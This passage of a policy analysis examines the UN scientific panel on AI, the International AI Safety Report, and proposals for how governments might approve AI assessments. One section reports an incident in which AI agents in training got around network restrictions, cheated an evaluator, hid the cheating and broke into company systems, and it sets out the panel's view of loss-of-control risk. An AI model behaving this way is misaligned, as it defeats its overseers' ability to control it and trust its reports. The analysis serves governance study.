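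Bengio has partly addressed this by reversing his decision to exclude companies. Their reviewers can now correct mistakes about their own systems, although this brings back the conflicts of interest he wanted to avoid. A reviewer from an AI company who knows that a draft understates what an unreleased model can do may point this out, but the rules do not require it, and the writers would still need a source they could cite.

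## The UN scientific panel on AI: no government approval

Most governments have no nominee advising on the International AI Safety Report, but all 193 members of the United Nations could take part in creating the UN AI Panel. In August 2025 they agreed, without a vote, on how to choose the panel's 40 experts and which topics to assign them, but they kept no power to approve what the experts write.

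The Panel has since published a report and a shorter brief, which give some idea of how fast forty people from every region can agree on what to say about AI and how much they leave vague.

### Negotiating a panel without an approval step

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments committed to a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting about policy. They worked out the details in 2025 and disagreed over how independent the Panel should be from governments. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a bigger role in nominating its experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

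Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so this is one side's account. The link they wanted, which he describes as "tenuous", was far short of line-by-line approval. The request makes sense given how poorer countries use the IPCC's approval sessions. Rich countries probably had less to lose without a link, since their universities and companies employ many of the leading AI researchers.

To show how the text developed, the table compares the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which is resolution 79/325, with two United Nations drafts of the same title: the second revision, from June 2025, and the fourth, from July.

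| Provision | June draft | July draft | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates' conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Sessions with the General Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
| Candidates nominated by governments | "Due consideration" | No mention | "Due consideration" |
| Cap on members | None | Two per employer | Two per employer or nationality |
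| Voluntary donations | No rule on publicity | Must be public | Must be public |
| Government approval of reports | None | None | None |

The clause on government nominations was dropped in July and restored in August. It gave the developing countries a little of what they had wanted, though the Secretary-General only has to consider governments' candidates. Governments also doubled the number of sessions at which they can question the Panel's co-chairs, who must hear their views but need not act on them.

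Governments controlled the Panel's subject matter more tightly than the wording of its reports. The June draft mentioned the "non-military domain" only in describing the Global Digital Compact, but later texts limited the Panel's own activities to that domain. The Panel has interpreted this limit as excluding autonomous weapons and the military misuse of chemical and biological agents. A government that did not want scientists to write about military AI therefore did not need to dispute the wording of the reports later.

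Governments also kept a separate forum, the Dialogue, for bargaining over policy. Under the July draft, they would have negotiated a declaration there on priorities for AI governance. The final text only asks the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to hold consultations on "common understandings". As in the ozone treaty, governments can disagree about policy without delaying the panel's findings.

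### Distance from companies and from the UN

There was much wider agreement that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies. Oweke doubts that it is, because four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

Governments also wanted to limit the role of the UN's own agencies, because these compete for mandates and money. According to Oweke, they wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help and were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The resolution instead calls for staff from across the UN system.

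That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, with members from two other UN agencies, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Panel adds that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The three people who helped edit its first report answered to the Panel on content and to the UN's university on administration. This separation is a reasonable safeguard, but governments evidently cannot rely on a vague resolution to produce what they intended.

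### The appointment vote

Secretary-General António Guterres chose 40 experts from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries. The United States demanded a recorded vote on their appointment, and the General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

The American delegation called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The delegation was objecting to the Panel's existence, as the Panel had not yet produced any findings. About six months earlier, the US had let the resolution that created the Panel pass by consensus.

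The Panel's supporters wanted different things from it. Uruguay, speaking for the main group of developing countries and China, stressed that these countries should be fairly included in decisions about AI. China also wanted the Panel to treat helping countries build AI capacity as a "core issue". Britain said that trust in the Panel's independence and rigour was essential if governments were to use its reports. Ukraine supported the Panel but worried that an expert Russia had nominated might have a conflict of interest.

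The vote reduced the Panel's political legitimacy somewhat but did not delay it. Unlike the majority in the IPCC's timetable dispute, the Panel's supporters could outvote their opponents without fearing retaliation at a later approval session. Two of the Panel's 40 experts are American, so it still has some expertise from the United States, which voted against it.

### What the resolution leaves open

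The resolution does not specify how the Panel should decide what its reports contain. It does not define consensus or set a rule for disagreements that members cannot settle. It also does not mention outside review or whether a member can publish a dissent. A 2025 proposal for two-thirds votes and recorded dissent would have answered some of these questions, but governments included nothing like it in the text.

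Oweke calls the resolution "vague" and explains that governments settled for less because they could not agree on a fuller set of principles. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member governments sets the rules of procedure. On the UN AI Panel, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write the rules as well as apply them. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

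The Panel's *FAQ*, written before its first report, describes how members were selected and what they must disclose, but gives no procedure for finalising a text. A week after that report came out, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that neither the Panel's report nor the documents about its organisation explained how members decide on content when they lack consensus. In October, three of them still listed the Panel's "structural opacity" among their concerns.

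The lack of rules meant that a new body with a deadline four months away could start writing at once. But it also means readers can't tell whether all 40 members of the UN AI Panel accepted a claim, a majority prevailed, or the doubters ran out of time. Readers of the International AI Safety Report can at least look up who has the final word.

### A report in 120 days

The panel's members first met on 3 March 2026 and published their report 120 days later, on 1 July. They met in person once, for three days, and held more than 60 meetings online. They are unpaid and have other jobs.

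The IPCC's two main rounds of review take at least 98 days, which would have left the Panel 22 days for everything else. The Panel's shorter schedule let it use recent evidence, including a news article from 1 June, one month before the report was published.

Governments had asked for an annual report in time for the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Panel's *FAQ* promised an "inaugural annual report" for that meeting. The Panel instead issued a "preliminary report" and committed to updating it during the year.

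The haste is visible in places. In the disclaimer, the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "not unanimous". The UN AI Panel's executive summary also mistakenly credits self-driving laboratories, where AI runs experiments, with speeding up materials discovery more than tenfold. In the body of the report, the same figure refers to the amount of data the laboratories produce, and ten times as much data does not necessarily make discovery ten times as fast.

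The Panel also cites a survey of economists and others that gives a figure of about 1.2% a year for US productivity growth by 2030. The main text presents this as AI's contribution, but the footnote presents it as total growth. The difference is large, because productivity would probably grow somewhat without AI.

Delegates at an IPCC approval session might have caught the error about the laboratories, and so might a careful outside reviewer with a week to spare. These mistakes are a good argument for review, but the reviewers do not have to be governments.

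### Where the report records disagreement

The Panel says its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus. It does this best in economics, where its report sets out widely differing forecasts. At the low end, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. Intermediate estimates have it raising economic output by 5% to 7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold while wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from about 60% towards zero.

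The Panel also explains part of the spread. In the survey it cites, respondents disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI would advance. Officials can act on this finding, for example by collecting better data on hiring.

The Panel treats jobs less consistently. It cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. In one chapter it takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. But the American figure covers a single age group, so the two results may differ for other reasons. In its closing chapter the Panel says, more cautiously, that current research allows no clear conclusion about the shape of the effects on jobs.

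The treatment of elections is also inconsistent. One chapter refers to documented cases of elections "heavily influenced" by deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of real people. A later page describes several incidents, including the presidential election that Romania's constitutional court annulled, and says some experts blame AI-enabled interference while others contest this. The earlier chapter doesn't mention the dispute. It looks as if different groups wrote the two passages and nobody had time to reconcile them.

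The report ends with seven areas in which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They include AI's effect on the whole economy, its environmental costs, and how much it helps private actors make biological weapons. This list may be the most useful part of the report for a research funder.

### Where the report stays general

The Panel is much less open about disagreement over losing control of AI. It writes that this risk "grows significantly" as developers give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. It gives no probability and does not mention that some experts consider the worst outcomes very unlikely. The Panel did acknowledge this disagreement in its September brief on the Hugging Face incident. The dispute was not new, so the members could have reported it in July.

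One possible explanation is that forecasts of economic growth are published as numbers, which a panel can list. Loss of control has fewer published numbers, and the members may disagree about it. A general statement that the risk is growing would then be easier to agree on than an account of who thinks what. This is a guess, since the Panel has not published its deliberations.

The Panel also lacks a fixed confidence scale like the IPCC's. It describes advanced AI's capacity for deception and the shortage of AI data in most languages in much the same matter-of-fact tone, although researchers dispute the first far more. It recommends "a balanced approach" to policy that combines binding law with voluntary codes, which hardly any government would oppose.

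Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds a similar problem in the Panel's definition of AI. The report defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of the people who design and train them. Salvaggio argues that this definition hides who is responsible, so the Panel took a political position while apparently trying to be neutral.

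The criticism applies more to the definition than to the rest of the report. The Panel writes elsewhere that private firms made 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 and decide on their safeguards and release. It also traces harms to "design and deployment decisions", a passage Salvaggio himself praises. Still, people are likely to copy the definition into laws and policies without the later pages.

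Tucker and colleagues argue more broadly that the Panel smoothed over its disagreements. They are right about loss of control, but clearly not about the economics chapter. The report also doesn't identify which of the 40 members objected to what, whereas Ireland's expert could sign two notes in the interim International AI Safety Report.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to the brief

The resolution allows the Panel to publish "thematic briefs" between its annual reports. In July the Panel listed possible subjects, including the environment, child safety and financial markets, but its first brief covered a subject that was not on the list.

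Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator, and tried to hide the cheating. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a human directing the individual steps.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
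|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 24 July | OpenAI promises a technical report but gives no date |
| August | METR reports on its independent investigation |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
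| 21 September | The UN AI Panel publishes its brief |

OpenAI at first contacted Hugging Face only as a customer worried about its own data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that the promise of 24 July came after rival executives had pressed for details.

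The brief appeared 67 days after the first disclosure. At the doubling times the Panel cites, AI capabilities would have grown by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5 in that time. OpenAI published its own account 41 days after the first disclosure, and the brief followed only 26 days later. A faster procedure would therefore have saved little time unless OpenAI had also released its evidence sooner.

### What the brief concluded

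The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. In the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that could lead to it. A system needs a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that let it do so. He says all three were present in this incident.

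The Panel says the immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. It is more worried about how developers now train agents, because training may produce an agent that has its own goals, disobeys safety rules it has understood and hides what it did. The Panel also thinks that a failure in one company could spread across borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

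According to the summary on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's website, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also does not treat the fact that these agents were stopped as proof that people could stop more capable ones. The Panel reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems, but does not recommend a policy.

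The press release is more dramatic than the brief. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is hard to reconcile with a brief that makes no predictions. Far more people will read the press release, so a panel that works by consensus should probably agree on that text too.

### A brief without final editing

The Panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", which in UN usage normally means that a document has not yet gone through official editing. The label does not indicate whether outside scientists have reviewed the content. Oweke says that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, but the Panel's rules do not specify how much less.

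The Panel will post updated versions at the same address and list the earlier ones below, so it can add new facts as they keep arriving and readers can see what changed. Government approval would make this almost impossible, since any correction to an approved sentence might need another meeting. However, the first version gets most of the attention, and the Panel released this one as world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly, when a mistake would have reached the most people.

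The most detailed criticism so far comes from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that OpenAI's system did what the company had built it to do. OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, the brief shifts blame from the company to the model and gives too little attention to legal liability.

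Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's language. The Panel explains that words such as "cheat" and "try" are shorthand and do not imply a humanlike mind, but it still writes that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues think the Panel is reading human motives into text that a language model produced because it was plausible in context.

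The complaint about language is fair, at least for that sentence, but the complaint about blame is weaker. The brief attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and deployment, and it discusses how civil liability might apply, including the difficulty of proving what caused the harm. Poor security and badly trained agents can both be to blame. Still, the brief would have served readers better if it had included a paragraph on the rival interpretation and the evidence for it, rather than leaving them to find it in the press.

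### Whether a consensus body can keep up

In October 2025, before the Panel had any members, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, predicted that the Panel would struggle. According to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), international bodies that seek consensus are "ill-suited to keep up with rapidly-changing technologies" and respond badly to unexpected crises.

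The Panel has worked faster than AEI predicted. It produced a report in four months and analysed an unexpected crisis in a little over two. AEI was thinking of institutions that represent countries, and its prediction fits the IPCC's governments well. But the Panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and do not have to ask a government for instructions.

The Panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, ten months after the first. Until then, the Panel's output depends largely on whether it keeps publishing briefs. By early December 2026, its website listed one brief.

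AEI's doubts about money and enforcement have held up better. The Panel depends on voluntary contributions, which for its first report came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder. The UN cannot make any country act on the Panel's findings, but the same is true of the IPCC's findings, and government approval would not change that.

### Whether the Panel is independent

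Tucker and colleagues argued in July that the Panel had asserted its independence without demonstrating it. They asked whether governments filter the Panel's texts, as they do at the IPCC. It is fairly clear that they do not, since the resolution gives governments no such role and the Panel claims full discretion over its content. Governments do set the Panel's calendar and scope, and three of them helped pay for the report.

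The researchers have a stronger case on money and personal interests. The Panel named its donors but not the amounts they gave or any conditions attached. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Other bodies do more, such as the European Medicines Agency, which keeps a searchable public database of its experts' interests, and the IPCC, which has a standing committee review confidential forms. The UN AI Panel's *FAQ* presents the duty to disclose as the main safeguard, but that duty is of limited use to outsiders who cannot see the disclosures.

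They also point out that the Panel criticises developers for testing their own systems and then relies on evidence from developers. This criticism of the Panel is partly unfair, because the Panel took its main charts of AI progress from the research group Epoch AI. But the Panel's page on AI's hacking abilities draws heavily on Anthropic's reports about its own model.

In September, a sharper accusation appeared in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, where Ahmed (2026) reported that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. In the title, Byline Times, a British newspaper, presented the UN's response as an acknowledgement of conflicts.

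A tie to a donor does not show that the donor changed the text. The Panel had just published a brief about a serious failure at OpenAI, which seems unlikely to have pleased people who had invested in the company. Tucker and colleagues would reply that stories about uncontrollable AI help companies advertise how powerful their models are. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing which members had which interests and who worked on the brief.

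Tucker and colleagues propose that the Panel publish its threshold for consensus and its treatment of minority views, which would take a few pages and delay nothing. They also propose a conflict-of-interest committee that could exclude members from a topic, which would take little effort. Their request for records of the deliberations is more doubtful, because members might speak less frankly and negotiate over the minutes, as governments have done at the IPCC. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money supports a particular report.

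The critics and their publisher disclosed ties of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published both articles, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

### Whether governments will listen

Oweke's warning about scientists who are isolated from governments applies to the Panel. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates its secretariat, took the opposite view when the report came out. In a United Nations press release, he called the realities the report describes "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". Neither claim is convincing, because the Panel summarised existing research without independently verifying it, and governments often set aside inconvenient reports.

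The Geneva Dialogue was a poor test because delegations had only two full working days to read the report, which came out on a Wednesday before the meeting began the following Monday. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page for the *Preliminary Report* offered the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. A small ministry could hardly have formed a position on the evidence by then, let alone consulted its own experts.

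The Panel has since had access to governments. On 23 September, two days after the brief came out, Bengio attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security. But there is little clear evidence yet that any government has adopted or dropped a policy because of the Panel's findings. The United States voted against the Panel but, as far as is known, has not publicly rebutted a particular finding.

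The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. These countries may be its most receptive audience, because their officials have few other sources that compare the evidence for them. They are also the governments that wanted a closer link to the Panel, so it has a reason to consult them early about which questions matter, even though they will not approve the answers.

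The General Assembly, where all governments are represented, may decide whether the Panel continues when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027. The Panel's next annual report is due a few months before that review. No delegation can delete a sentence from the report, but the 40 experts, who want their work to continue, will write it knowing that governments could end the Panel.

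## The 2024 proposal for two separate reports

In August 2024, a month before governments committed to a UN panel on AI, Pouget and colleagues proposed two separate reports. The UN would produce one, through a slower and more political process than that of the panel it eventually created. A separate group of scientists would produce a faster report on advanced AI. The proposal grew out of a July workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The paper's 24 authors noted that they did not all agree with every point, so the paper is an example of author consensus in a loose sense.

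### Why one process cannot do everything

Ideally, an assessment would come out at least once a year, meet high scientific standards, cover every important AI issue and win over governments worldwide. Pouget and colleagues think these aims conflict too much for any single process to achieve them all.

A report limited to the risks of advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. The proposal includes China, France, and many low-income countries in this group. A broader report might attract those governments, but it would take longer and give everyone more to argue about. Britain and the United States might complain that it diluted the discussion of risk.

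The choice of evidence and control over the text also create conflicts. Peer-reviewed research is published too slowly and omits what companies know about their own systems, but using company data requires vetting sources that have a stake in the result. Scientists can work quickly if they control the text, but governments are more likely to accept a report they helped write.

One organisation can publish both a broad annual report and short papers on narrow subjects, as the UN AI Panel now does, so a difference in scope does not require two institutions. The conflict over control is harder to manage, because one text can't both go through government negotiation and avoid it. This is the best reason for having two reports.

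### Who would control each text

Scientists and governments would write the UN report together, as they do at the IPCC, over a cycle of several years. It would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, with separate working groups so that every country would find something useful in it. Pouget and colleagues also see value in the negotiations, since the people involved will meet again in other international talks and in domestic policymaking. They concede that copying the IPCC may be too ambitious, because the IPCC has become more politicised and similar bodies have been less successful.

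An international group of independent academics would have editorial control of the other report, which would appear at least once a year. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would have little say after that. This report would continue the work of the International AI Safety Report, with more countries involved, a permanent home and long-term funding.

It would also have better access to company data than the International AI Safety Report, which has no trusted intermediaries to gather it. Such intermediaries, for example the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up, could collect test results and usage figures from developers, then aggregate or anonymise them for the scientists.

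Pouget and colleagues considered UNSCEAR, the UN's radiation committee, as a model for the UN report, but thought AI needed more involvement from governments. UNSCEAR deals with a fairly stable science, avoids economic questions, and has only 31 member countries, whereas AI affects whole economies and concerns every country. They also warned that a purely technical UN report could dilute the material on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

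That description closely matches the panel the UN later created. However, the proposal added that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable option.

### Three possible hosts

They did not want the UN to host the independent report as well. The UN had no secretariat with the technical knowledge of Britain's AI institute, and a political process in the same organisation might compromise the scientists' independence. They compared three other possible hosts: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD (a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries) and the International Science Council, a nongovernmental body of scientific organisations.

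| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

"Robustness" means that the host can keep working despite political or commercial disputes among its members and funders. The institutes had technical staff and industry contacts, but they were new and came from a small group of friendly countries. The OECD had long experience producing yearly expert reports, but China is not a member, and member governments must reach consensus on decisions. The Science Council had the widest membership, but it often raises money project by project and might have less leverage over companies.

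Pouget and colleagues called these ratings initial indications and did not choose a winner. The strong rating for the institutes' robustness now looks generous. It rested on the assumption that a small, technically minded group would be unlikely to have dramatic disagreements, yet the United States, one of the group's most important members, had left the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel by 2026. A host that needs consensus among governments would be more exposed to such a break. This favours the Science Council, if it can be funded.

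None of the three took over the report. Britain still provides most of the secretariat.

### Exchanging findings without sharing a deadline

A memorandum of understanding would link the two reports. In it, the UN would formally request the yearly report as an input to its own. The memorandum could also specify how the UN would use the findings. The two bodies could give each other membership or observer status, hold joint events, and share advisers or staff.

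Pouget and colleagues warn against making publication of the independent report depend on the results of the UN process, because delayed negotiations would then delay the report. The IPCC's timetable dispute, which had lasted nearly three years by December 2026, shows how long such a delay could last. They also worry that officials would press the scientists to make their findings match the negotiated text.

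The UN should not rely on the independent report alone, because governments that had no part in it might feel excluded and reject both reports.

A formal link may not be necessary. The UN had no such link to the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change commissioned by the British government, but still drew on it. However, the Stern Review was a single large study that stayed relevant for years, while an annual AI report would have to attract attention again with each edition.

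### Whether approval would carry over to newer findings

If the UN report took three years, like an IPBES assessment, AI capabilities would grow between 35-fold and 512-fold over one cycle at the doubling times that the UN AI Panel cites. Governments would be approving capability findings that the independent scientists had already replaced two or three times, and approving the old figures would not oblige them to accept the new ones.

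Government approval could still help with things that change slowly, such as the definition of loss of control or which kinds of test give strong evidence that a safeguard works. If the next annual report applied what governments had agreed and found that a safeguard had failed, a government could not easily dismiss the method. The UN's formal request for the report would also help, because governments would have accepted the source before they knew its findings.

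But government approval of the UN report could also weaken the faster report. A government that disliked a new finding about cyberattacks could cite the older, milder wording in the UN report and point out that no government had approved the new finding. If neither report had been approved, readers would judge them by their evidence and how recent they were.

### When the two reports disagree

The 2024 paper has no procedure for handling disagreements between the two reports. Pouget and colleagues hope that the UN would take the independent report seriously if it were good enough. This is optimistic, since governments sometimes delay IPCC text even when its authors are in the room.

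Governments would cite whichever report suited them, as they already can with the many existing reports on AI. Readers would also be unable to tell why the two reports differed. When independent scientists write both reports, a difference usually reflects their evidence or judgement, but if governments negotiate one of them, it might reflect only a last-minute bargain.

When the Montreal Protocol's technology panel disagrees with a committee's report, it can attach its own comments. The UN could similarly be required to list each finding of the independent report that it did not adopt, with reasons. Governments could still choose the version they preferred, as long as they did so publicly.

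### Whether the same experts would write both

Pouget and colleagues expected some scientists to contribute to both reports and thought this would help align them. The leadership has overlapped considerably. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN AI Panel, which writes the other report. Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil has been a senior adviser to the Safety Report and sits on the panel. Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, helps staff the Safety Report's secretariat, and several members of its community contributed to the panel's preliminary report.

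The supply of independent specialists is limited. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, a late-2024 post on the OECD's AI website, reports that 42% of people with AI doctorates stayed in academia in 2011, but under 20% did in 2022. Over 70% went to industry. The UN AI Panel also needs economists, lawyers and doctors. *Panel Members*, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, lists expertise in policy, ethics and impact alongside technical AI and safety, so only some of the 40 members are specialists in advanced AI.

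Panel members also have a heavy workload. Bengio told the General Assembly in June 2026 that most of them had two or three meetings a week, according to the UN transcript *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing on the Independent* (2026). A government-approved report would add long negotiations that its authors would have to attend.

Over 100 people contribute to the Safety Report, so the same experts probably would not have to write everything. But the two reports are less independent than they look. At the June session, Britain asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the Safety Report. Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair, replied that the panel had "relied upon the synthesis" in that report. Ministers who see the same warning in both reports may therefore be seeing a single assessment of the evidence.

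### What governments built instead

When the proposal came out, drafts of the Global Digital Compact already called for annual UN reports. Governments kept that plan and did not adopt the idea of a slower report that they would help write.

| Feature | Proposed UN report | UN AI Panel | Proposed independent report | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the text | Scientists and governments | 40 experts | Independent academics | Chair, with a writing team |
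| Frequency | Every few years | Annual, plus briefs | At least annual | Roughly annual, with updates in 2025 |
| Scope | Broad | Broad, but non-military | Advanced AI risks | Advanced AI risks |
| Host | UN | UN | Permanent international body | Britain, provisionally |

The half of the proposal that called for government co-authors has not been carried out. The independent half exists, but without the permanent home or wider membership that Pouget and colleagues wanted. Much of the link between the two reports comes from Bengio and the citations. The UN also nominates a member of the Safety Report's advisory panel.

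Governments can negotiate at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Dialogue's July 2026 session as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. But governments discuss policy there and do not assess evidence, so the Dialogue only partly substitutes for a report they have helped to write.

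The UN's choice is a partial test of the 2024 argument. Pouget and colleagues feared that a scientist-led UN report would dilute the discussion of risk, and they wanted to leave fast work on advanced AI to another body. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is now doing that work, and so far it has not obviously diluted the discussion. It warned in July about losing control of AI and devoted its first brief to the subject. In the brief's press release, the panel added that AI safety may be becoming a question of collective security.

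However, there are signs of the pressure they expected. In June, India asked the panel to give "equal attention" to helping developing countries benefit from AI. Ressa told delegates that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A separate report with a narrower subject and a chair who can settle disputes is still useful because it can go further than the whole UN panel would.

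The 2024 proposal was also right that one process would have trouble meeting every aim. The panel worked fast and covered a great deal, but it made avoidable errors and lacked American support.

### Arguments for and against the missing half

Oweke worries about scientists being isolated, but he has not called for a government-approved report. He thinks the panel can earn political legitimacy by deciding its working procedures openly, showing that it is independent, and representing diverse perspectives. His view counts against the 2024 plan, even though he was a negotiator for a side that had wanted closer ties with governments.

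The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which had co-hosted the 2024 workshop, proposed a compromise in its submission *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). Experts would draft the annual report, and a government council could review it and add footnotes. Working groups could release shorter reports as preliminary drafts on their own authority. This would have given governments a visible role in the main report without delaying urgent findings, but the final resolution included no such council.

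Few governments seem to want the missing report, the one they would approve. Delegations from every region spoke at the June session, and many made requests about content, but none asked for the right to approve the text, according to the UN transcript. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, stressed the role of member states in future arrangements for AI, which could be the start of such a request. But India, which has firmly defended consensus at the IPCC, told the panel to "avoid becoming a forum for political negotiation".

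Bengio also warned the Assembly that a panel that made concrete recommendations would soon become politicised. He was answering Uruguay, which had asked on behalf of the main group of developing countries and China whether the report would include any. He explained that each member could have refused to sign off on the report and had the disagreement stated at the end, though nobody did. No single member could therefore veto what most of the others thought.

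Under government consensus, the United States or Paraguay could have blocked the panel's appointment in February 2026, and either could block a sentence in a report that governments must approve. Starting a new body would also take time. The OECD post supports the two-report plan but notes that the IPCC took nearly a decade to launch and two more years to publish. The UN AI Panel published its first report 22 months after the Global Digital Compact.

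## The 2025 proposal for two-thirds votes and recorded dissent

If governments were willing to vote on an AI report, they could approve it without each having a veto. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed this in spring 2025, while governments were still negotiating the UN panel. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) sets out who would write each report, who could change it and how many votes a change would need.

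### Who would write and who would vote

The UN General Assembly would elect a council of 40 member states for three-year terms, with three or four seats for each region and the rest open to any country. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, none of them currently working for a government or a company, would write the annual report. The Secretary-General would propose the experts and the council would approve them.

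Four working groups would cover AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on economies and societies, access to AI, and its use for the UN's development goals. Each would have 15 to 20 outside specialists, up to three of whom could have ties to industry. The scheme would need 75 to 100 experts in total, about twice as many as the UN AI Panel has.

| Report | Who writes it | Who releases or approves it | What governments can do |
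|---|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly report on each subject | Working group, by consensus | The group releases a preliminary draft; two thirds of the expert committee approve the final version | Nothing |
| Urgent report | Working group, by consensus | Same as above | Request a topic |
| Annual report | Expert committee, by consensus | The council, by consensus or, failing that, by two thirds | Amend it by two thirds; any state on the council can add a dissenting footnote |

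A working group could publish a preliminary draft as soon as its own members agreed on it. Governments would get findings on each subject twice a year instead of once. Urgent reports would come out faster still, though Morse and colleagues set no deadline for them.

On a council of 40 states, the experts' text of the annual report would stand unless two thirds, or 27 states, voted to change a passage. A government that disliked a sentence would have to persuade 26 others, whereas at the IPCC it can keep objecting. If it failed to persuade them, it could add a footnote. Advisory councils of companies and of civil society groups could also add footnotes, but only by unanimous agreement, which rival AI companies might rarely reach.

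Morse and colleagues do not specify what happens if the council fails to approve the finished report. Fourteen states could threaten to vote it down unless the experts softened a passage, though they would be far too few to amend it. A rule that the experts publish on a fixed date, with or without approval, would remove this threat. The plan also has no fallback if the experts can't reach consensus. It relies on a norm of including every credible position, so that a dissenting expert gets a paragraph and has less reason to hold out.

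### The cost of agreeing and the cost of losing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the standard theory of how many people should have to agree to a decision. It appears in Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, an online chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a member of a group who chooses a voting rule before knowing which decisions will come up. If *K* of the *N* members must agree, the chooser expects two costs:

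- *E*(*K*), the harm from decisions that others make against the chooser's wishes. It falls as *K* rises and reaches zero at unanimity, when the chooser can block anything.
- *D*(*K*), the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of agreements that never happen. It rises with *K*.

The best rule is the *K* that minimizes *E*(*K*) + *D*(*K*). At that point, requiring one more person to agree would increase the burden of bargaining by at least as much as it reduced the harm from unwanted decisions.

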